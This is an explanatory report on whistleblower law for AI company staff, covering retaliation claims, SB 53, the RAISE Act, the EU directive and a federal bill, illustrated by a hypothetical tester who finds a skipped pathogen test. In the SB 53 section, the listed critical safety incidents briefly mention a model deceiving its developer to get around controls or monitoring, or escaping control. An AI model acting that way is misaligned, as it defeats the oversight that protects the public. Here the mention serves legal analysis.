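Wang's fear could come true even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three, because their former colleagues can't easily avoid the same mistake if nobody has told them what it was.

Suppose the tester would lose $200,000 if her company fired her, and answering one evaluator's question is worth $1,000 to her. She will answer only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below 0.5%. If she can't tell which subjects are forbidden, she might put the risk at 2% even for a harmless answer. Her expected loss is then $4,000, so she says nothing. A rule that listed the forbidden subjects could reduce the risk for everything else to almost zero. She might then tell evaluators far more, even if the list were fairly long, and the company's real secrets would be safer too.

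Anthropic's instruction to share information except in listed categories is a good start. A fuller rule would answer the questions an employee is likely to have before a conversation:

- Which evaluators can she talk to, and does she need a manager's permission?
- Which subjects are off limits, and whom can she ask about a doubtful case?
- Which apps can she use, and may messages disappear?
- Will the evaluator tell the company who said what?
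- What happens if she reveals too much by mistake?

The rule should also entitle anyone the company disciplines over contact with an evaluator to written reasons and a review by someone outside their management chain. The company could keep the reasons confidential, but the employee would still have something specific to answer, which Korbak says he never had.

A clear list can still exclude information that matters for safety. Companies have good reason to protect model architectures, because rivals could copy them, but the three OpenAI researchers feared that new architectures would make models' reasoning harder to read. A company could let staff describe a design's effect on safety without explaining how the design works. An employee could then tell METR that a new model does much of its reasoning in a form people can't read, and METR could ask the company for a test of how much its monitors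 would miss.

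## When general law protects the person who reports

In every US state except Montana, a private company can normally fire an employee at any time and for almost any reason, including that she talked to an outside evaluator. Employees are equally free to quit, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Was it something I said?* points out that family obligations and uncertainty about finding another job keep many from leaving. Someone who loses her job after raising a concern can sue only if what she did fits an exception to this at-will rule.

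Judges created the broadest exception, which forbids firing someone for a reason that violates public policy, such as their refusal to lie in court. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count 44 states with some version of it, but add that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific law that the employer broke. Congress has created other exceptions, often for one industry at a time, with separate statutes for airline, nuclear and food workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* covered forty federal laws, eleven of them passed after 1999.

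### The parts of a retaliation claim

Suppose the tester who found the empty folder tells her manager in writing that the company released the model without the pathogen test, and six weeks later the company fires her. To win a claim, she first has to show that her report was a protected disclosure. The report has to be about a kind of problem the law covers, and she has to have made it to someone the law recognises. Most laws don't require her to be right, as long as she reasonably believed what she reported.

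She also has to show that the company knew about her report. Anonymity can therefore hurt an employee as well as help her, because she may struggle to prove that her manager guessed who made the report. Brook Jackson's retaliation claim against Ventavia failed partly because she hadn't alleged that the company knew about her contact with the FDA.

The company must then have taken an "adverse action" against her. OSHA, which investigates retaliation complaints, defines this as any action that would discourage a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Its examples include leaving an employee out of important meetings, isolating her, falsely accusing her of poor work and threatening to report her to the immigration authorities. As written, this definition covers much of the subtle retaliation that AI company staff say they expect.

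Finally, the tester has to connect the report with the punishment. OSHA gives the example of a worker who tells her employer that she has reported a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refuses to let her swap shifts, though her colleagues still can. The timing and the unequal treatment both suggest retaliation. The tester's gap of six weeks is longer, so she would want other evidence, such as a colleague who missed the same deadlines and kept his job.

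Even if she proves all this, the company can still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway.

### How much her report has to matter

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at listed companies, an employee has to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. She has to prove that this is more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company then has to prove its defence by "clear and convincing evidence", which is considerably harder. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) says about a dozen other federal laws also use the "contributing factor" standard.

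For example, a jury might accept that the tester's report contributed to her dismissal but think there was a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway for missing deadlines. The company would win under the ordinary standard but probably lose under the higher one, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether an employee must also prove that the company meant to punish him. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS, and financial rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him not to alienate the traders and later recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray in early 2012.

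A jury awarded Murray $903,300, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that treating a whistleblower worse because of his report is enough, even if nobody bore him ill will. UBS argued that this would make innocent employers liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that an innocent employer can defend itself by showing that it would have treated the whistleblower the same way if he hadn't reported anything.

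In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, over one judge's dissent, so Murray still didn't get his money. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. For example, if a company decides to fire someone for unrelated reasons and then asks its lawyers whether she might sue because she once reported a problem, her report has affected the dismissal but hasn't helped cause it.

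According to Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court declined in November 2025 to give the case a second hearing, so the test still depends partly on where an employee sues. The difference in wording would probably change few verdicts, but because of it Murray lost his award and, according to Insurance Journal (2025), another $1.77 million for legal bills. Nearly 14 years after his dismissal, he still had no final judgment in his favour.

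The jurors in Murray's case asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision, or also someone who had merely declined to fight for Murray. The trial judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's report had affected the decision because of it. This matters in a large company, where the executive who approves a dismissal may never have heard of the report. If only that executive's reasons counted, a manager could punish a whistleblower by misleading the executive about the whistleblower's work.

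### Which reports qualify

The most important general laws cover quite different problems.

| Law | Whose staff | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Listed companies | Suspected securities violations and several kinds of fraud | A supervisor or the federal government |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Listed and private companies | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
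| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Most private employers | Hazards to workers | The employer or OSHA |
| False Claims Act | Companies that may have defrauded the federal government | That fraud | The company or the government, or through a lawsuit |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employers in California | Suspected breaches of any federal, state or local law | The company or a public body |
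| New York Labor Law 740 | Private employers in New York | Suspected breaches, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |

Small differences between these laws can decide a case. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act didn't protect him because he hadn't told the SEC, according to the ABA Journal. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes that internal reporters can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they complain to the Labor Department in time. But Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't help most employees of unlisted companies. To be protected, they may have to tell the SEC before their boss, though most companies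 ask for the opposite order.

The tester's report fits none of these laws easily. A missing pathogen test endangers the public more than it endangers her colleagues, so the workplace-safety law probably doesn't apply. If the company is publicly traded, she could argue under Sarbanes-Oxley that it misled shareholders about its testing. In California, she could argue that it broke consumer protection law by advertising tests it hadn't run. New York is one of the few places where she could base her claim on the danger itself. Even there, she would have to explain why the danger was "specific" without results from the test that would have measured it.

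*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists other laws that protect federal employees, railway workers and employees in Illinois who warn about danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. Federal law also protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which might help staff at AI companies that sell to the government. A court could still ask how the danger relates to the contract.

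None of the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces is written for staff who report unsafe drugs or medical devices. The closest is the food safety law of 2011. According to OSHA's *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, it protects reports of any violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is also the main law on drug safety, but it covers only the staff of companies that handle food. The consumer product safety law excludes drugs and devices. An employee of a cereal maker who reports contamination can therefore rely on the food safety law, while a chemist at a drug maker has to show that the contamination also involved fraud, endangered workers or broke a law that her state's courts will consider.

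A whistleblower may also need protection from a lawsuit by her employer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it doesn't clearly cover disclosing a danger that breaks no law.

### When reporting is the job

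Reports that employees make as part of their jobs can be harder to protect than complaints from people with no responsibility for safety. *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which involved a prosecutor's memo questioning a search warrant, denied free-speech protection to statements government employees make as part of their official duties. Private-sector employees can't assert that constitutional right against their employers, so their protection depends on the wording of each whistleblower statute and how judges read it.

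In 1984 one federal appeals court ruled that the nuclear whistleblower law protected a quality inspector's internal reports, while another ruled that it protected only people who had gone to the government. An inspector who reported a bad weld to the plant's managers could therefore be protected in one part of the country but not in another. Congress amended the law in 1992 to explicitly cover internal reports.

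The False Claims Act has caused a related problem for compliance staff. In *Ramseyer v. Century Healthcare* (1996), an appeals court ruled against a manager whose job included checking that her employer followed the rules of Medicaid, a public health programme. The court held that her reports of violations looked like an ordinary part of her work and hadn't put the company on notice that she might help bring a fraud case. Congress has since widened the act to protect efforts to stop fraud, which weakens the court's argument, but someone in a compliance job would still be wise to say explicitly that she is alleging fraud.

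For the tester, this could depend on how she words a single sentence. If she enters "pathogen results missing" in the team's tracking system, the company can say she was doing routine work. If she writes "I believe we have misled customers about this test, and that may be illegal", the company can hardly claim it didn't understand. But colleagues may resent the accusation, and a team that treats every missing result as a potential lawsuit will find it harder to discuss problems openly. California and New York handle this better, because their laws protect a report whether or not making it was part of the employee's job.

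### Why rewards suit fraud

A whistleblower who brings a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act files it under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it immediately. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, or 25–30% if she wins alone. The former Illumina director received about 19% of that company's settlement.

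The SEC pays 10–30% of the money it collects when original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Foot Locker's $148,000 fine over its exit agreements would therefore have been too small to earn anyone an award.

These programmes need a violation, a defendant who can pay and money to divide. Fraud usually involves all three, but a safety danger may involve none, particularly if the warning comes early enough. If the tester persuades her company to run the pathogen test and fix the model before anyone misuses it, she may prevent a disaster, but there will be no payment for her to share.

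Rewards based on the amount recovered can also encourage people to wait. An employee who reports after the government has bought $40 million worth of defective drugs could earn twice as much as one who reports at $20 million, but by then more patients would have taken the drugs. The False Claims Act reduces this incentive because a later whistleblower generally can't bring a suit based on the same facts, so an employee who waits could lose the whole reward to a colleague who files first.

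### A contaminated drug and a dangerous model

Two warnings about equally serious dangers can have very different legal consequences. Suppose a chemist at a listed drug maker in Texas finds that managers knowingly shipped contaminated tablets. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, paid $20 million for them. When she tells the head of quality that the company is defrauding Medicare, the company fires her.

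Texas law would do little for her. Its public policy exception covers employees fired solely for refusing to commit an illegal act, and nobody asked her to commit one. But the False Claims Act protects her attempt to stop the fraud and entitles her to reinstatement and double back pay if she wins. Sarbanes-Oxley may help too, since the company may have misled its shareholders.

She can also bring a qui tam suit. The act allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus penalties. If the government took over the case and the company settled for twice the loss, or $40 million, she would receive $6 million to $10 million. Even a 5% chance of getting $6 million is worth $300,000 on average, more than the $200,000 that retaliation would cost in the tester's example. She would still need enough savings to wait, because the drug whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed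 waited an average of 4.9 years. The government could also ask a court to dismiss her case, as it did with Jackson's fraud claims.

Now suppose the tester works in Texas for an unlisted AI company with no federal contract. This time the company runs the missing pathogen test and finds that the model gives a novice substantial help. Its executives decide to keep selling the model. They have told investors about the risk and never promised the public to withdraw a model with this result. The tester objects, and the company fires her.

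She probably has no claim unless one of the newer laws written for AI companies applies, even though her warning might concern more deaths than the chemist's. She can't point to a fraud, a hazard to workers or an order to break the law. She also can't expect a reward, because the government has lost no money and the SEC has nothing to penalise.

The tester would have a better case if the executives had lied about the result. Wilson and colleagues point out that if employees are protected only when they allege that their company misled investors, staff at a company that makes no safety promises have less protection. General law therefore gives cautious companies a small incentive to promise less.

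### Fewer injuries, but few successful claims

The best evidence that protection from retaliation makes people safer comes from ordinary workplaces. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14% of the fall in US fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of the public policy exception. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990. States adopted it when a suitable case happened to reach their courts, so the timing probably had little to do with how safe their workplaces already were.

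The researchers compared how injuries changed in states that adopted the exception with how they changed over the same years in states that hadn't. They measured injuries by counting OSHA inspections that followed a death or several hospitalisations, then checked the results against separate records of workplace deaths. Injury rates fell by 11–13%, beginning around the time of adoption, and the fall lasted at least five years. Fatal injuries outside work showed no similar pattern, which makes it less likely that these states were becoming safer in general.

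In a 2022 draft, Johnson and colleagues explain how they reached the 14% figure. The share of US employees in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points between 1980 and 1994, and the exception cut fatal injuries by about 12.4%. Multiplying these gives a nationwide fall of 5.6%, which is about 14% of the actual 41% fall.

The exception also protected workers who claimed compensation for injuries, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing. Statutes that specifically protected whistleblowers had a smaller and less certain effect. They worked better where employees could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost pay. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues found a similar pattern for state laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Injuries fell more at workplaces in states that adopted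 these laws than at the same firms' workplaces elsewhere, and stronger laws had larger effects.

The exception may affect AI companies less than factories. A factory owner pays for injuries through insurance premiums, fines and lost work, so ignoring complaints about hazards is expensive, but an AI company may pay nothing for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The exception also reduced injuries more in unionised workplaces, where workers have help using their rights, and few AI researchers have a union.

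The laws seem to reduce injuries even though few people win their claims. OSHA reached 3,649 determinations on retaliation complaints in the 2023 fiscal year.

| Outcome | All 25 laws | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (2%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 17 (15%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 73 (64%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 10 (9%) |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 42 (1%) | 12 (11%) |

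Some of the dismissed complaints were no doubt weak, and an employee who loses at OSHA can sometimes win later before a judge. But these figures leave out many complaints for which OSHA never opened a case. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, according to its latest budget request.

An employee punished for raising a workplace-safety concern faces extra obstacles. She has only 30 days to file a complaint, and she can't take the case to federal court herself. If OSHA's investigator agrees with her, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue, as Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains. Employers pay no fine for this retaliation, though they may have to compensate her.

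Delays are common. In early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close a retaliation investigation, although workplace-safety cases have a 90-day limit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. In a sample of cases from the region that includes California, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) found that 88% had overrun their legal limits, by an average of 634 days. The average age of OSHA's open cases fell from 187 days in fiscal year 2024 to 151 in 2025. But its whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, and the Labor Department has proposed moving responsibility for 24 of the 25 laws to a new office.

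A law that rarely compensates people for retaliation can still lead them to report. In the original example, speaking up was worth $30,000 to the tester, but it would take $2,000 worth of effort and she expected a 20% chance of losing $200,000 to retaliation. Suppose a law gave her a 24% chance of recovering the full $200,000 if the company retaliated. Her expected cost would fall from $42,000 to $32,400, which is still more than $30,000, so she would stay silent. But if fear of a lawsuit also reduced the chance of retaliation from 20% to 18%, her expected cost would fall to about $29,400 and she would report.

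## Laws and bills written for AI companies

The tester in Texas probably had no claim because she had reported a danger rather than a breach. She might well have one in California, where SB 53 protects some AI company staff who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. A federal bill has been before the US Congress since May 2025.

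### Who SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies may have crossed the thresholds since. Many employees, like outsiders, can't easily check how much computing power a company has used, so they may not know whether the law covers their employer.

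The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whom SB 53 defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
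- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so an employee who writes to a senator may have less protection than she expects.

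A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage.

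These limits leave out some serious dangers. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is. The threshold also produces odd results. For example, an employee could probably report a biological risk with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, but not one with a 90% chance of killing 40.

### The tester and the engineer

The tester who found the empty folder is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess whether models could help someone make a pathogen. As under New York's law, she would struggle to show a specific danger without the test result. But she doesn't need to show one if her employer is a large developer that promised the test in its published framework, because failing to follow the framework is itself a breach of SB 53. The empty folder is her best evidence of that breach, for which the Attorney General can seek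 a penalty of up to $1 million.

She would have a weaker case if the company had promised the test only in a blog post. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a summary of amendments by the California Legislature. An executive who didn't know that the team had dropped the test could rely on that exemption.

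An engineer who maintains the company's storage system might notice the same folder, but he probably isn't a covered employee, because assessing catastrophic risk isn't part of his job. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or to include only part of the safety team. If he reports a broken framework promise, he is protected under either reading, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a breach of state law. If the company has broken no law, his protection depends largely on whether he is a covered employee.

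| What the company did | Does California law protect the tester? | Does it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a test that its framework promised | Yes | Yes, under the general law |
| Skipped a test that it had never promised | Only if she has other evidence of a catastrophic danger | Probably not |
| Ran the test, found a catastrophic danger and lawfully kept selling the model | Yes | Probably not |

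This distinction has some basis, because people who assess risks for a living are more likely to judge them correctly. But the engineer might have read a message in which executives discussed the bad result, and he wouldn't need to understand pathogens to see that it mattered. Neither law clearly protects him for passing the message to the tester, either.

The engineer would be better off in New York. Its general law covers specific dangers to the public, and LawAI says that serious harm to even one person can be enough. New York also has its own law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. New York employees can already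 report breaches of state law, which would include violations of the RAISE Act.

### The channel, the contract and the remedies

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

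How the tester words her report therefore affects who reads it. If she writes only that "the team dropped the pathogen test", the officer who approved the release will see her report. If she alleges that he knew about the missing test, the company has to withhold it from him. But she may not know whether he knew, and an accusation she can't support would make her report less credible.

LawAI found that SB 53 lets an employee use its anonymous reporting channel if she has a concern in good faith, but bans retaliation against her only if she also had reasonable cause for the concern. An employee who was honest but badly mistaken could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if a manager identified and punished her. SB 53 also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

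A frontier developer also can't make or enforce any policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. The tester could therefore tell the Attorney General about the empty folder despite her confidentiality agreement, but she couldn't tell a journalist or METR. The company must tell covered employees about these rights by displaying a notice at work or by sending them one every year and having them acknowledge it. This should help, since many AI company staff don't know what protection they have.

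If the company retaliates, the tester can sue under the employee-friendly "contributing factor" standard and may recover her lawyers' fees. She can also ask a judge for an injunction, such as one reinstating her while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An injunction could matter more to her than damages, given how long Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted. California's general whistleblower law also presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The company fired the tester after six weeks, so it would have to show that the firing wasn't retaliation.

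The fines are small for a large developer, which takes in more than $1.3 million a day. The maximum penalty for breaking a framework promise is less than a day's revenue, and the maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000 per violation, is about ten minutes' revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost much more, and a company might fear the publicity more than the fine or the lawsuit.

### The European rules

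The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more people than SB 53, but only if they report a breach. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The tester and the engineer would be equally protected if EU law governed their contracts. Citizenship makes no difference, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers.

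The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In July an EU law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* confirms that the act's general start date did not change, so the whistleblower rules seem to have begun on time. Protection may still vary between countries. Koivula and Koch warned that some might be slow to add the AI Act to their national laws, and a European Commission report in 2024 found that several had implemented the directive poorly.

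The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones. If the tester worked in Paris under a French contract, skipping the test might be a breach even if her employer had never promised to run it, though the company could argue that its other tests were enough. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the rules cover risks from a model that a company uses only internally. SB 53 is clearer on this point, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model.

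### Inside, outside or public

An employee in the EU can report to her company, to a public authority or to both. The directive doesn't require her to report internally first, but governments must encourage it if the company can deal with the breach effectively and she sees no risk of retaliation. A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

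The directive protects an employee who goes public only under certain conditions. She is protected if she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. If the tester reported to the company and the authority on 1 October, she could normally go to a journalist in early January. She could go public at once if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach was an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authority carried a risk of retaliation or had little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

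The waiting period works better for a persistent breach than for a model launch, because the public could use the model for three months before an employee was free to speak. An employee who speaks sooner because she thinks the danger is imminent risks a court later finding her belief unreasonable.

If a company punishes a whistleblower, she only has to show that she reported a breach and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must justify what it did. No contract can take these rights away. To discourage abuse, governments must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

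Several companies have promised somewhat more than the directive requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen say signatories agree not to retaliate against people who tell authorities about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds to believe what they say. The risk doesn't have to involve a breach. This comes close to the protection for reporting dangers that the directive lacks, but the code doesn't create a right in employment law.

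### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to an AI provider can send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language. They can then answer questions and follow the case through a secure inbox without giving their names.

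AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the office's tool as the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel. Three dedicated staff receive the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office follows the EU whistleblowing directive's deadlines for replies. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral source, but it conceded that it couldn't verify the protections in practice.

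For the first eight months, users of the tool had little protection beyond secrecy. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the directive's ban on retaliation would not automatically apply to AI Act reports until August 2026. Staff in California can use the tool too, but they don't get European protection if their employer finds out. They might use it anyway, because the office specialises in AI and can enforce the act against companies that sell in Europe.

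### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect whistleblowers at AI companies throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill lists it as still in committee, with no recorded hearings.

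The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the violation or danger was real, and could report it to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and it would give the engineer the same rights as the tester.

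The bill's clause on dangers also contains an unusual condition, a company's "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove this phrase, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. The phrase would let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response, though a legislator might want it because a company that has already fixed a problem seems to deserve some credit.

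Suppose the company in Texas had responded to its bad pathogen result by adding a filter that its staff could easily get around. The tester would have to persuade a court both that the danger was serious and that the filter was inadequate. If she had a 70% chance of showing the first and, having done so, a 60% chance of showing the second, her chance of showing both would be 42%, and she would still have to prove retaliation.

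Another gap in the federal bill is that the tester couldn't report the skipped test as a violation, because breaking a safety framework violates SB 53, a state law. She would have to argue that the missing test was a danger. Gitau and colleagues propose covering breaches of state AI laws too, though they accept that this would complicate the legal doctrine.

An employee who wins her case under the bill would get her job back and double back pay, but it isn't clear whether back pay includes unvested shares. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and wins a year's back pay. If the court ignores the equity and doubles only her salary, she gets $557,000, the same as she would have earned anyway. If it includes the equity, she gets $1,114,000. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue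 for each act of retaliation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

### Danger or illegality

Companies can reasonably object to any law that protects reports of danger, because an employee who loses an argument about a launch can sincerely describe almost any powerful model as dangerous. If a law protected only reports of illegal conduct, both sides would know from the rules what the company must do. But AI develops faster than the law, so that test would leave staff like the Texas tester unprotected. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses a very similar case to argue against it.

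SB 53 is a compromise: it protects reports of danger but sets a high threshold and limits who can make them. The threshold uses precise numbers, but nobody can count the victims of a new model in advance, so a cautious employee who can't tell whether there would be 30 or 300 may stay silent. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is vaguer but easier for her to apply, and courts and lawyers can draw on three decades of case law from the law that protects federal employees. LawAI suggests that lawmakers worried about leaks could keep this broad test but require people to report to a secure government office.

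Letting staff report breaches of the company's own policy solves part of the problem, because the company has already written down what it considers safe. SB 53 also limits companies' incentive to promise less, by requiring large developers to have a framework and to publish a justification when they materially change it. A company could still replace "we will run the pathogen test before every release" with "we will assess biological risks as appropriate", and an employee who runs the tests would have much less to report. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing certain tests into the law, but would then have to keep the list of tests up to date.

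### Contractors and outside evaluators

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law covers only employees. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Outside evaluators are in a similar position. If a METR researcher discovers that a company has hidden a test result, the company can't fire her because she works for METR, but it can end her access or stop working with METR.

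Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

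The best argument against wider coverage is that companies still mostly give evaluators access voluntarily, and might sign fewer agreements if ending one could lead to a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting a company defend itself with proof that it would have ended the agreement anyway. They would also have to decide what an evaluator could win, since an organisation that works unpaid has no lost wages to recover.

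### Secrets and public disclosure

SB 53 reduces the risk of leaking company secrets or dangerous details mainly by limiting who can receive reports. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law and requires the Attorney General to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety before passing a report to another agency.

If the tester sent the Attorney General technical details of a dangerous but legal model, the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets might not cover her. She could argue that suing her over the secrets was forbidden retaliation, but SB 53 doesn't mention such lawsuits. The EU's directive is clearer, because it makes revealing a trade secret lawful if the employee had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to expose a breach. This applies even to public disclosures that meet the directive's conditions.

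No US law written for AI companies protects staff who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them under conditions much like Europe's, but not for disclosing classified information. This would give staff some of what the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter asked for in 2024. Companies can fairly object that if the employee turns out to be wrong, a published secret can't be made secret again. Public disclosure is therefore most justified when officials have had the facts for months and done nothing, and the employee can describe the danger without explaining how to cause it.

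### Rewards

Neither SB 53 nor the EU tool offers rewards for reporting. The SEC's reward programme is the obvious model, and Koivula and Koch credit it with more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. But AI safety penalties are too small for a similar programme to work in the same way. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of the maximum penalty for one breach, the reward would be $300,000, about six months' median pay for an engineer at Anthropic.

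A larger reward could tempt people to report weak suspicions. Gitau and colleagues mention the alternative of giving an employee who wins her retaliation case the shares she would have earned by staying. This would reduce what she stands to lose without tying her payment to the size of the disaster she uncovers, but she would get nothing unless the company had retaliated against her.

### Whether the agencies can act

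A legally protected report must still reach someone who can understand it and has the power to act on it. The California Attorney General's office is well suited to the tester's original complaint because its lawyers can see that a written promise has no records to support it. The office would need a biologist to assess a complaint that the pathogen test was too easy.

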